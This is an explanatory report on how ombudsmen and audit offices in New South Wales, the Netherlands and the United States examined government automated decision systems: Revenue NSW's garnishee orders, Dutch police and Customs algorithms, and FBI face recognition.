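Revenue NSW relieved much of the hardship while the investigation was open. In August 2016 it began telling banks to leave at least A$447.70 in each account, a minimum that had risen to A$587.50 by 2024. It also began charging its A$65 garnishee fee only once per person and dropped the fee for smaller debts. Refund requests fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 the next year.

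The machine-learning model followed in September 2018. Revenue NSW trained it with the records of about 60,000 people whom staff had already judged vulnerable, out of some 4 million. The model uses patterns in details such as age, size of debt, past payment plans, time in prison and whether the person's address is public housing to estimate the chance that someone is vulnerable. The rules exclude anyone who scores above 35 per cent. In November 2018 this kept about 2,800 people, who owed up to A$27 million, out of the queue. In *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, the agency's chief executive argued that AI had therefore protected people from enforcement and had not emptied their accounts.

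Johnston had a point, since the orders came from ordinary rules. But it is hard to tell how well the model works. Revenue NSW reported 96 per cent accuracy. If that is the share of all people whom the model classified correctly, it means little, because known vulnerable people made up only 1.5 per cent of the agency's records, and a model that flagged nobody could score higher on the full set. If it is the share of vulnerable people whom the model identified, the result is much better. Even then, the standard was the staff's past judgements about who deserved a refund, which may have missed people who never asked for one. The ombudsman left the model's design outside the scope of the 2024 investigation, so the office did not test the one part of the system that used machine learning. Complaints kept falling after the agency introduced the model, to 28 in 2019–20, but more than half of the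 drop from the 2015–16 level came earlier, after the agency introduced the simple minimum balance.

### Why the automatic orders were unlawful

In December 2018 the office suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. The agency instead added a human approver in March 2019. Michael Barnes, then the ombudsman, closed the investigation two months later, after the agency promised to check its process against federal guidance that was still under revision. When his office followed up in November, the guidance had not appeared. Revenue NSW had not sought legal advice, because it thought the approver had removed any doubt.

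The office then hired its own barristers, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman had not done about Robodebt in 2017. James Emmett and Myles Pulsford gave their opinion in October 2020. Under the Fines Act, the head of Revenue NSW or an authorised public servant "may" make a garnishee order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against that person. The barristers reasoned that being satisfied is a state of mind, which only a person can have, and that the power to make an order does not exist until somebody has reached it, even if software has applied the rules correctly. Nobody had reached it for the orders made between January 2016 and March 2019, and the barristers could not identify anyone who had decided to make them.

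The NSW Ombudsman published the legal opinion with its special report to Parliament, *The new machinery of government* (2021). The New Daily (2021) reported that the state's Labor opposition called the system "Robodebt 2.0". Revenue NSW did not obtain its own written legal advice until after the report was published, six years after it had switched the system on.

A court would probably never have ruled on whether the orders were lawful, because hardly anyone had a reason to sue. Someone who proved that an order was unlawful might get the money back but would still owe the fine. Litigation ended Robodebt, but only the ombudsman was likely to check these orders.

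### The official and the traffic lights

From March 2019 an official had to approve each day's file before it went to the banks. The official received a single summary report covering everyone on the list, with a spreadsheet of the underlying data. The summary showed a green or red light for each of 27 checks, such as whether everyone was between 18 and 70 and whether anyone was bankrupt or dead. On 23 March 2020 the list had 7,386 people, so an official who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing it would have had less than four seconds for each person.

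The software had already applied these rules when it chose the names, so the lights were almost always green. A red light meant a coding error or a mismatch between two sets of rules. The official could remove the affected file, run the report again and approve the rest. The check was a reasonable test of the software, but it gave the official very little to decide.

Emmett and Pulsford did not object to approving people in batches. They thought an official could lawfully skip the individual files after considering what sort of information they contained and reasonably concluding that it would not change the decision. But the official could not give "conclusive effect to the output of an information technology application". They also doubted that the summary gave the official enough information. One line referred to a "Period for Issue after EN" of 21 days, and the barristers could not tell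 whether this was the waiting period in the Act or whether the approver knew.

Revenue NSW rewrote the form twice. In May 2021 it added a statement that the legal conditions were met, but cited sections of the Act without explaining them. In March 2022 it added an explanation of every light, a statement that the official was satisfied enforcement was authorised, and a box to tick to confirm this. Emmett, now working with Erin O'Connor Jardine, still thought the process unlawful in May 2023, because nothing showed that officials understood what they were deciding. Miller opened the second investigation in June. The agency suspended the system and consulted the state's Solicitor General, who concluded in August that the form in use since May 2022 complied with the Act.

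The lawyers disagreed mainly about how much the official had to decide. The Act provides that once its conditions are met, enforcement "is to be taken". The Solicitor General read this as mandatory, which left the official to confirm a few facts. Emmett came to prefer a reading that let the official decline to enforce, and he also thought the official had to consider seizing property or placing a charge on land instead of issuing a garnishee order. The choice matters to the debtor because seizure usually takes things a person can live without, while a garnishee order can take money needed for food. The Solicitor General replied that comparing the options each time would be too burdensome given the volume of decisions. He also conceded that a court might find it artificial to suppose that one person could consider thousands of debtors at once.

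Miller accepted the Solicitor General's opinion, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on its government's senior legal adviser. But he warned that the argument about volume risked being circular. Decisions under the Act were not this numerous in 1996, and became so because of the automation whose legality was in question.

The Ombudsman therefore found the fully automatic process "contrary to law" and made no adverse finding about the process used since March 2022. He called the process used in the three years between them "wrong", but did not find it unlawful. Revenue NSW insisted that its officials had been properly trained and had really made the decisions, and he had no testimony from them to contradict it. He could establish, however, that the form did not give officials a clear and complete basis for deciding or properly record that they had decided. The system ran in full for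 little more than a year of those three years, because the agency suspended it for long stretches during the pandemic.

The second investigation also revealed that Revenue NSW had used the same system from 2018 to 2020 to collect other debts, such as ambulance bills, under a different Act that gave officials a wider choice. Miller found this contrary to law until March 2019 and wrong afterwards. The NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices* reproduce all five legal opinions and the successive approval forms, so readers can check his reasoning against the opposing advice.

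### Checking that a human is in charge

When an agency says a human makes the final decision, it may mean only that someone presses a button. The Revenue NSW case suggests that a reviewer should start with what that person sees. At Revenue NSW, it was a page of lights whose labels two barristers could not fully interpret. The reviewer needs the actual screen or form, and should ask the approver to explain each item without help. The reviewer should also check what the page leaves out. Miller recommended that Revenue NSW flag any message from a debtor that might bear on the decision, because an approver who saw only green lights would not otherwise know about it.

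The reviewer should then find out what the approver can change. An approver who can remove a name only when the software reports an internal fault has no real power over the result. The revised form stated that officials did not have to follow the recommendation and could consider other kinds of enforcement. A reviewer would want to know how often officials had departed from the recommendation. A very low number would not prove rubber-stamping, since the rules might be good, but an agency that has never recorded a refusal should have to explain why.

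In a 2023 speech, *Avoiding (and investigating) automated maladministration*, Miller made a similar point about relying on a tool's signal. He described a "non-human intelligence tool" that picked out people for the police, then revealed that he meant drug-detection dogs. Police policy had treated a dog's signal as enough by itself to justify a search.

Records are the hardest part. The Solicitor General thought a ticked box would be initial evidence that the official had read and understood the form, and that anyone challenging an order would have to prove otherwise. That may satisfy a court, but the Solicitor General acknowledged that someone can tick a box without reading the page. Logs of how long each approval took, written reasons for removing names and interviews with approvers would be better evidence. A reviewer could also add a few ineligible debtors to a test batch and check whether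 the official notices them. The changes that made the process lawful were mostly changes to a form, which improved the evidence that a person had decided but did not show that the person would notice a mistake.

### A map of the state's automated systems

The garnishee case had come to light by accident, so the office set out to learn what other systems the state was using. It commissioned university researchers, who surveyed departments, agencies and local councils, searched official websites and annual reports, and studied a few systems closely. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) included software that merely recommends or guides a decision, whether or not it uses AI. The survey was therefore broader in scope than the Netherlands Court of Audit's count of AI systems.

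The ombudsman ran the survey without using legal powers to compel answers. It found 213 systems, but several major departments did not reply. The office then sent the results to every department and invited corrections, and all of them answered. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) lists 275 systems, 198 in state government and 77 in local councils, including some that were only planned. Nobody independently checked the entries, and some officials had admitted informally that they were reluctant to share details that might attract scrutiny.

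The total is a poor measure of how much the state automates, and Weatherall and colleagues called their work "a mapping, not a counting". Only 35 of the 128 councils replied, and all 77 council systems came from 14 of them. The researchers left out clinical decisions, internal office processes, and public schools and hospitals. They also let officials decide what counted as one system, so a small council's minor tool and the transport department's huge platform might each be listed as one entry. At the registry of births, deaths and marriages, staff disagreed about whether the system was their main database or the online form that used it.

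Fewer than half of the systems for which agencies gave details had any legal input at the design stage, and the researchers found little sign of outside audit or legal review. Very few systems had a clear public notice that they were in use. The state's AI Assurance Framework, in force since March 2022, did not apply to older systems or to software without AI, so it would not have covered the rules used to issue the garnishee orders. The government was reviewing the framework when the map was published. The ombudsman concluded that a complete register would need compulsory reporting.

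When Miller published his findings in April 2024, the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW had promised to carry out all of his recommendations. These included reminding banks to leave protected welfare payments alone and telling the public how to challenge an order. The promise was politically easy, since Labor was now in power and the announcement blamed the previous government. The Audit Office of NSW has since examined how Revenue NSW treats people in hardship, using figures up to 2024–25. One recommendation in its *Report snapshot* is that the agency better document the governance, risk management and ethics of the AI and automation it uses to collect fines and debts.

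## The Netherlands Court of Audit and government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an audit office and not a law court, chooses which systems to examine, whereas the ombudsmen in Canberra and Sydney learned of faulty automation through complaints, press reports or an agency's own admission. In 2021 it published a standard test for government algorithms. It applied the test to nine systems in 2022, asked 70 organisations about their AI in 2024, and reported in May 2026 on algorithms at the police and at Customs. The systems range from fixed rules to AI that learns from data, though the 2024 survey covered only AI that learns from data.

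### A standard test

When the court began examining algorithms, the government had no common list of requirements for them. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) noted when it announced its test that most of the algorithms in use were fairly simple. They sent out letters or made a first selection of benefit applications, and a smaller number used AI. In the accompanying report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the auditors concluded that algorithms served the government's interests first and the citizen's second. Officials recognised the importance of privacy but took little account of ethics. The auditors wanted people to be able to understand how the government uses an algorithm and to know where to ask questions or object.

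The court wrote its test in consultation with many government organisations. It covers five subjects, and in plain words an auditor's questions run roughly like this:

| Subject | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Governance | What is the algorithm for? How will the agency know whether it works? When will the agency replace it? |
| Model and data | Can the agency explain the results? Are the data good enough? Has anyone updated the algorithm since the law changed? |
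| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the risks to personal data? Has it told the people concerned? |
| IT controls | Who can get into the system and change it? Would a log show who changed what? |
| Ethics | Could the algorithm treat some groups unfairly? Can a citizen find out how it works and object? |

Ethics overlaps with the other four. In its 2026 audits, the court scored discrimination under privacy and the ability to explain results under model and data.

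Each of the court's questions is tied to a risk, according to the court's explanation, which is reproduced by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European audit offices. The likelihood of the risk and the damage it would do depend on the sophistication of the technique, the quality and source of the data, and the algorithm's effect on citizens. The auditors examine what the agency does to limit each risk, then rate the remaining risk as high, medium or low. For example, one risk might be that somebody alters an algorithm unnoticed. If twelve people share an administrator's password and the system keeps no log, the remaining risk is high, even if nobody has ever misused the password.

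An agency can therefore fail an audit without having harmed anyone. It can also pass while making bad decisions, because the auditors mainly examine controls and do not recalculate thousands of cases. Much depends on how closely they question the agency. An agency may wrongly answer that a change in the law does not affect its software, as Australia's employment department did over the Targeted Compliance Framework.

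*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the INTOSAI Journal, the magazine of the world's audit offices, lists a trial of the test's usefulness among the aims of the 2021 project. The larger trial took place in 2022.

### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Netherlands Court of Audit chose one algorithm from each of nine organisations for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Every algorithm had to be in current use, and the auditors looked for ones with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a range of policy areas and both simple and complex techniques.

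Three met all the basic requirements. They included the algorithm that sends traffic fines to the right address and the one that helps decide whether a person is medically fit to drive, so an algorithm did not have to be trivial to pass. The other six failed:

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
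| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether a foreign national was already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judged the quality of passport photographs | Same gap, and no means of verifying the supplier's work |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helped decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
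| Benefits department | Helped award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helped assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The last three failures are more mundane than the first three and probably easier to fix. The housing benefit algorithm pays out automatically when an application meets all the conditions and sends the rest to an official. The auditors were concerned about who could access the system and its data. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access.

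In the passport case, the identity office had bought an algorithm and left the checking to the seller. It could not establish for itself that the software judged photographs correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination. A single accuracy figure from the supplier would not rule that out. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good photographs of light-skinned applicants and 8 per cent of good photographs of dark-skinned ones. If nine applicants in ten are light-skinned, the overall error rate is 2.6 per cent, which looks harmless. To find the difference, the office would need its own set of photographs with known correct results and the right to run them through the supplier's software. The office had also not assessed the consequences for data protection.

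The police algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System, drew the most attention. The auditors found that the police had not checked it for bias, though they did not find that it was biased. Such forecasts can go wrong without anyone intending it. If the police record more thefts in one district because they patrol it more, a forecast built on those records will send more patrols there, and the patrols will record more thefts. Within a week of the audit, Mutluer and Van Baarle, both members of parliament, asked the justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, whether she agreed that, without an adequate check, nobody could conclude that the selection criteria were free of discrimination (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2022).

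The minister later raised a technical objection in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament. The court had assessed the police against the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's general privacy law, and failed them, but the police handle data under their own privacy statute. The minister said it was impossible to predict whether the right statute would have led to a different result. The objection is reasonable, and any standard test is open to it, because the same questions have to fit both a pension office and a police force. But it concerned the marks for privacy law, not the finding that the police had not tested the system for bias.

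The court did not want ministers to conclude that they should switch algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank dropped an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, makes four recommendations. Two repeat advice from 2021: agencies should put agreements with suppliers in writing and continuously monitor whether suppliers keep them, and they should protect algorithms and data with working IT controls. The two new recommendations are that agencies should check for bias throughout an algorithm's design and use, and that ministers should look at algorithms when they supervise public bodies at arm's length from central government. The recommendations on suppliers and bias call for continuous checking by the agencies themselves,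 which an audit office that visits at intervals cannot do for them.

In the interior ministry's formal reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work through the shortcomings with the organisations and to inform the House before the summer recess. She coordinated digital policy, but the police, the pensions office and the benefits department answered to other ministers, so most of the repairs were outside her direct control.

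### Seventy organisations describe their own AI

Parliament could not learn from nine audits how much AI the government had. For the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the court asked 70 organisations to list every AI system they were using, or had tried out in the previous five years. All of them replied, and the court also interviewed 11 of them.

The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status. Most organisations that used AI had three or fewer systems in use, while the police had 23 and the employee insurance agency had 10. The most common purpose was knowledge work, such as searching internal documents or transcribing interviews. About a third of the systems affected citizens or businesses directly, and 82 of those supported inspection and enforcement, some by predicting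 who was likely to break a rule. Seventy-three systems were generative AI, and eight of these were in use.

The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 AI systems in use were meeting expectations. They also reported no documented risk assessment for more than half of the 287 systems that were running or on trial. For 81 of these, they said nobody had weighed the risks, and for another 74 they did not know whether anyone had. Some of the systems were at an early stage, and some used only public information. But a third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment, which is harder to excuse.

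Organisations that had assessed the risks had used methods ranging from a full human rights assessment to a short checklist. Several said that a thorough assessment took a long time and that they could not tell when it was good enough. A few had used the court's own audit test from 2021.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5 per cent) appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. This did not necessarily break any rule, because not every system had to be registered and national policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish those with a significant impact. Tweede Kamer (2025), a parliamentary paper, describes filling the register as a multi-step process that starts with the algorithms and AI systems inside each organisation. An agency without a complete list of its systems will leave gaps in the register even if it is willing to publish.

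The survey also drew attention to agencies' incentive to understate the risk of their own systems. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements, limited-risk systems mainly require openness with users, and minimal-risk systems bring no further duties. The developer normally decides which class applies, and the organisations had built 115 of the 287 current systems entirely in-house. In those cases, the agency that would have to do the extra work also decided whether it was necessary. US agencies face a similar incentive when they decide which systems in their inventories count as high-impact.

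The organisations classed 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not classify the other 42. The court did not establish that anyone had underrated a system to avoid extra work. It relied on what the organisations reported, without checking whether the answers were correct or complete, and this type of study makes no judgements or recommendations. Many of the low ratings may well be right, since most of the systems did internal work. Still, 30 is a small number for a government that reported 82 systems for inspection and enforcement alone, including some that had ended. Some interviewees were not sure whether their organisation was using prohibited systems.

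### Suspicious cars on the motorway

In May 2026 the court returned to the police to audit a system called iTrechter. The findings are in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), its annual report on the Justice Ministry. The software searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that may point to crime. Specialist staff build these patterns, called profiles, with the officers who will use them. The auditors followed one team, which works on motorways and other main transport routes.

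A camera scans every passing vehicle, and the software reports a hit if the vehicle fits a profile. Officers then decide from experience which hits to pursue. They may not use their police powers based on one hit alone and must first observe further suspicious behaviour. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and they may use it for no more than a year.

The auditors checked 48 risks under four headings: governance, data and model, privacy, and IT. They concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. Officers often discussed the profiles with the people who built them, so mistakes were corrected quickly, and the police considered whether a profile was necessary and proportionate before switching it on. The result was much better than the Crime Anticipation System's four years earlier, but the two systems do different jobs, so the difference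 doesn't show that the Crime Anticipation System improved.

The most serious omission was that the police had never made a data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the privacy risks and the measures against them. The law requires one because the police process personal data on a large scale with iTrechter. The prosecutor's approval partly served the same function, but the form that officers filled in for a new profile had no question about whether they were allowed to use the data for that purpose. The procedure also did not address indirect discrimination, which happens when a neutral criterion mainly affects one group. For example, a profile for vans that visit a port at night and leave within the hour, several times a week, might catch smugglers, but it would also catch cleaners on split shifts. If most of the cleaners belonged to one immigrant community, the police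 would stop members of that community more often, even though the profile did not include ethnicity. The police did try to refine a profile when they noticed such an effect, but they had no procedure for checking whether a profile had one.

The police were also badly placed to notice, because they did not track how many hits officers pursued or how many of those produced a result. Suppose officers pursue 100 hits and find a crime in five cases. That is impressive if random stops would have found one, but poor if officers using their own judgement would have found ten. Without the figures, the police could not show that iTrechter was worth having. They also could not compare success rates for different groups of drivers, which is one of the more practical ways to find indirect discrimination.

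The software was old and fragile, and in the worst case it could fail beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years.

The justice minister answered the draft report on 29 April 2026. His letter discussed national security strategy, delays in criminal cases and convictions recorded under the wrong name, and referred the court to an annex for his response on algorithms. The court pressed him on two of the first three subjects in its published afterword and did not mention iTrechter.

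Parliament's committee on digital affairs took more interest. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the court's answers of 9 June to the committee's questions, and some are blunter than the report. The court had reported that the police gave too little justification for using certain data in "some" profiles. When the committee asked how many, the court said about half of those it had examined. It confirmed that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. It also explained that the police had been unable to show that the system was fully secure because parts of the software were too old for them to demonstrate that ordinary security principles were in place. The committee also asked how the court had tested the cameras against privacy law. The court had not tested them, because it had examined only iTrechter, so the audit would not have covered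 a case where a driver was stopped after a camera misread a number plate.

### Customs and the profiles that found nothing

The court published a second algorithm audit the same month, in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). Customs uses thousands of risk profiles to decide which shipments to inspect. Hundreds concern strategic goods, here meaning weapons and products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. Customs staff choose the profiles, which are simple rules that do not learn from data. The rules compare details on each customs declaration, such as the type of goods and the countries of the sender and receiver.

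In 2024 Customs carried out 500 more inspections than it had agreed with the foreign ministry. The auditors examined a few of the profiles behind the inspections and found that several had produced at most one hit that year. Customs had set up another profile incorrectly, so all but one of its hits were invalid, and the valid one turned up nothing. A further profile had 31 hits, some of which Customs said were justified. The agency's own procedure required it to evaluate profiles by what inspectors found, but in the evaluations that the auditors saw, staff had mainly counted hits and inspections, which cannot show whether a profile is useful.

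The auditors checked 50 risks and found that Customs met none of the standards for IT controls. It could not show that it controlled access, kept proper logs or could restore the system from a backup. An unauthorised person might therefore change a profile without Customs being able to trace who did it or when. A smuggler of weapons parts would have reason to pay for such a change. The court thought the privacy risk was lower than for algorithms that select people, because the profiles concern goods. However, Customs did not know how many of the firms it inspected were sole traders, whose business data are also personal data.

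### Whether anyone went back

It is unclear whether all six algorithms that failed the court's 2022 audit were fixed. The State Secretary promised to see to the repairs together with the organisations that had failed, which left much of the checking to the people responsible for the faults. The court kept auditing algorithms in 2023 and 2024, but the algorithm findings in its 2026 reports on the Justice and Finance ministries concern other systems.

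Those reports suggest that the weaknesses the court found in 2022 also affected other algorithms. The police had not tested the Crime Anticipation System for bias, and they also had no safeguard against indirect discrimination in iTrechter. Customs had the same problem with access rights that the court had found at six of the nine organisations. An agency can fix the algorithm an auditor names without changing how it manages algorithms in general.

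The court did follow up on one algorithm at the Benefits department, though not the one for housing benefit. In its report on 2024, it had asked the finance minister to better control the risks of a system called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"). A year later, the department had drawn up a plan for its IT and for meeting the privacy requirements, but the court expected the work to need attention for years. The follow-up took up two short paragraphs in a report of more than a hundred pages, but it gave parliament an outsider's statement that the work was unfinished, which the State Secretary's 2022 promise had not.

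The annual cycle makes such visits easy to arrange. The court reports on each ministry every year, and parliament cannot formally clear a minister's accounts until it has received the court's approval of the state's accounts as a whole. The court applies more or less pressure depending on how it classifies a problem. If it declares a "shortcoming", the problem goes into a chart that tracks the minister's progress each year. To get it removed, the minister needs a plan based on an analysis of the causes, a realistic timetable, a named person in charge and evidence that the measures work. As a last step, the court can lodge a formal objection. It considered doing so in 2026 over the delays in criminal cases, but decided against it because parliament had already demanded a plan.

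Neither of the algorithms audited in 2026 received that label. The court treated the Customs profiles as a point for attention, a milder category, and put iTrechter in a chapter on bodies outside central government. It did declare a shortcoming in the resilience of Customs' IT as a whole, so the court may follow up more strictly on the access problems than on whether the profiles find anything.

### Nine systems or 433

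In its deep audits, the court found faults that the agencies had not known about or had not looked for. Customs could not have reported its wrongly set profile in a questionnaire because it had not noticed the mistake. The identity office might truthfully have answered that its supplier's photograph software worked, and the court learned that the office had no way of knowing this only by asking for proof.

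Such audits are slow, however. At nine a year, the court would need about 32 years to audit the 287 systems that were running or on trial in 2024, and by then hardly any of them would still exist. The 2022 result of six failures out of nine also can't be used to estimate the failure rate of Dutch government algorithms in general, because the court had picked algorithms where it expected trouble.

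Even the in-depth audits covered only samples. Customs publicly presents its hundreds of profiles for strategic goods as one algorithm, and the auditors examined only a few of those profiles. The researchers in New South Wales had the same difficulty deciding what counts as one system.

The survey gave parliament a rough idea of how much AI the government used, where it was used and how little of it the public could see, which the audits could not do. It also showed what organisations did not know about their own AI, because they lost little by ticking "unknown". It was much less reliable on questions where an organisation had a reason to slant its answer. By design, it excluded AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, military and national security systems, and every algorithm whose rules people had written by hand, which would have ruled out both the Dutch Customs profiles and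 Robodebt.

The two methods work better together. The court used its 2021 overview to help choose the nine algorithms it audited in 2022, and an auditor could use the 2024 list to test whether agencies are understating risk, as they have an incentive to do. The auditor would draw systems at random from the 155 in the minimal class and classify each one afresh, because choosing the riskiest systems would leave out the ones that agencies may have misclassified as harmless. If 15 of the 155 were in the wrong class, a sample of 30 would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Thirty short checks of a single question would take far less work than thirty full audits, and agencies that knew about the draw would have a reason to classify honestly. The sample would still miss any system that an agency had left off the list. One organisation told the court that its suppliers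 were building AI into ordinary software so often that it might well acquire some without knowing.

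## The US Government Accountability Office and FBI face recognition

The Dutch auditors seldom went back to an algorithm that had failed. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, has followed the FBI's use of face recognition since 2016 in a public tracker of its recommendations. Each entry gives the evidence on which the GAO closed a recommendation, so readers can see how long the FBI took and judge how much proof the GAO accepted. Because face recognition software compares patterns in photographs, nobody can check it by hand against a statute, as was possible with Robodebt. Somebody has to measure how often it finds the right person.

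### How a face search works

The FBI's own system held about 30 million photos, mostly police mugshots, of 16.9 million people when GAO published *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). A police officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a cash machine's camera. The software compares features such as the distance between the eyes, scores every searchable photo for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones in order. The officer can ask for 2 to 50 candidates, and the default is 20. The system always fills the list, even if no face is a close match, and the officer has to decide whether anyone on it is worth investigating.

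FBI agents sent pictures to a unit called FACE Services. Its 29 specialists also used face recognition systems belonging to the State Department, the Defense Department and 16 states, which mostly held driving licence photos. In all, the unit could search 411 million photos. A specialist looked through the results and sent the agent the one or two best matches, or none.

Two figures describe the accuracy of such software. The detection rate is how often it finds a person who is in the database. The false positive rate is how often it wrongly matches someone to a person in the database. Suppose a tester runs 100 searches for people who are in the database. If the right face appears in the list of 50 in 86 of those searches, the detection rate is 86 per cent. If the tester looks only at the first ten faces in each list, the right one might appear in 70 searches, which would lower the detection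 rate to 70 per cent.

The tester then runs 100 searches for people who are not in the database, so any match is wrong. If the software reports only faces that score above a cut-off, and 20 of the searches return at least one face, the false positive rate is 20 per cent. A higher cut-off would reduce that rate but would also lose some of the 86 correct results. If the software must always return a full list, all 100 searches produce wrong faces, however accurate it is.

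### The audit of 2016

Before accepting the system, the FBI required a detection rate of at least 85 per cent and measured 86 per cent, but it tested only lists of 50 candidates. Officials did not know the rate for shorter lists, including the default of 20, but expected it to be lower. The test database held 926,000 photos, about a thirtieth as many as the real one, and larger databases contain more lookalikes. The FBI had also set a limit of 20 per cent on false positives, but it later decided that the limit was irrelevant to a list of 50 and never tested the false positive rate.

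The FBI had not checked the accuracy of its partners' systems. Its officials preferred to search every available database because they thought an occasional good lead from a poor system justified the time spent on useless lists. GAO replied that although specialists can discard wrong faces, they cannot recover a right one that the software left out. According to the unit's own figures, about 5 per cent of its searches of the FBI's database between August 2011 and December 2015 produced a face worth sending to an agent, compared with 0.6 per cent (210 out of 36,420) of its searches of the state systems. Without detection rates, the FBI could not tell whether most of the suspects had no licence in those states or the states' software had missed them.

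The public had also learned about the searches late. Federal law requires an agency to assess the privacy risks of a new system that handles personal data, and to publish a notice describing the records it keeps. The FBI had published an assessment in 2008, when the system was only a plan, but did not update it before starting a pilot in December 2011, in which states ran more than 20,000 searches. The Justice Department, the FBI's parent agency, approved an assessment for FACE Services in May 2015, more than three years after that unit started work, and a new one for the system that September. The department published a notice covering face recognition on 5 May 2016, eleven days before the date of the audit report. Until then it had relied on a 1999 notice about fingerprints, which mentioned "related criminal justice information".

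The GAO made six recommendations. The department agreed with one, partly agreed with two and rejected three. Its main technical objection was that the system could not produce false positives, because it supplied leads and did not identify anyone. The objection had some merit, since a system that always fills its list will always return wrong faces. But police can still question an innocent person because of a lead, and the government's own standards institute considered both the detection rate and the false positive rate necessary. The GAO kept the recommendation and reworded it slightly. It might have been more useful to measure how often a specialist or officer chose the wrong person from the list, but none of the six recommendations specifically covered that.

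### Closing the six recommendations

Progress was slow at first. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2017) reported that the department had fully carried out none of the six recommendations and still disputed three. In April 2019 the head of the GAO wrote to the Attorney General about the recommendations. By then, agencies across the government had carried out 77 per cent of the GAO's recommendations from four years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *FBI not following GAO recommendations for face biometrics*. Two months later, Goodwin's GAO testimony to a House committee, *Face Recognition Technology* (2019), reported that the FBI had completed one of the six. FBI specialists could by then search 641 million photos, including those of 21 states.

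The department and the FBI supplied most of the remaining evidence within about a year of that hearing:

| What the GAO recommended | Reply in 2016 | Position in June 2019 | Main evidence for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why privacy assessments were late and fix the process | Rejected | Begun | A 30-day limit on the department's review, and 19 approvals in a year, up from five |
| Do the same for public notices | Partly agreed | No action | The same time limit, and four notices in about seven months, up from one in the previous year |
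| Audit whether searches follow FBI policy | Partly agreed | Done | Eight audits of the system's use and one of FACE Services |
| Test accuracy at every list length | Rejected | No action | A research centre's test of lists from 2 to 50 |
| Review accuracy in real use every year | Agreed | Begun | Repeated searches in January and April 2020 |
| Check that each partner's system is accurate enough | Rejected | No action | A survey answered by 13 of 21 states and the Defense Department |

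The department's first reply was a poor predictor of what it would do. GAO closed two recommendations that the department had rejected, on evidence from the summer of 2019. The only recommendation the department had fully accepted was among the last to close, on evidence from 2020.

According to GAO's tracker, a federally funded research centre reported to the FBI in December 2017 that the system met the required detection rate at every list length. The FBI gave GAO this information only in June 2019, the month of the hearing, so it had apparently had most of what the auditors wanted for a year and a half. In May the department had still been rejecting the recommendation, so Goodwin told Congress that it had taken no action. The FBI's own witness, however, told the committee that the bureau had made progress on validating accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *FBI and TSA legal footing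 criticized at House committee facial recognition hearings*.

The test did not measure how often searches matched the wrong person, although the recommendation had asked the FBI to identify the false positive rate. The GAO closed the recommendation anyway, partly because a person reviews the candidates. The department had made a similar argument in 2016, but it did not convince the GAO then.

For the yearly review, the FBI first sent its users a paper about the system and reported that nobody had complained. Goodwin did not accept the lack of complaints as a review. Users would also rarely know that a search had missed someone. The FBI then built a tool that runs the same searches on different dates and compares the results, which were consistent between January and April 2020. This comparison would catch an update that made the system worse. But software that misses the same faces every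 time would also produce consistent results, so the tool does little to measure accuracy.

The evidence on partners' systems was the weakest. The recommendation covered each outside system, but eight of the 21 states had not answered the survey when the FBI reported the results in August 2019. FBI officials said none of the replies raised concerns. The GAO had read the questions beforehand and thought they would help the FBI judge the systems, but a state that had never tested its software would have had little to report.

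The FBI's audit of FACE Services had a similar gap. It concentrated on the rules for using the FBI's own databases, although GAO had been particularly concerned in 2016 about how FACE Services specialists used other agencies' databases.

The department had better evidence on privacy assessments because it could count them. It sped up approval partly by checking only whether a document was legally sufficient, not editing its wording. But the original complaint was that assessments were published after their systems went into use, and the number of approvals does not show whether each one was published in time.

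### Tools that agencies did not record

The 2016 audit covered the FBI's own system and those of its government partners. FBI officials told the auditors that the partners' databases contained no photos from social media. Within a few years, agents could upload a picture to Clearview AI, a company that had gathered about 3 billion photos from public websites, roughly 75 times as many as the FBI's own system held by 2021.

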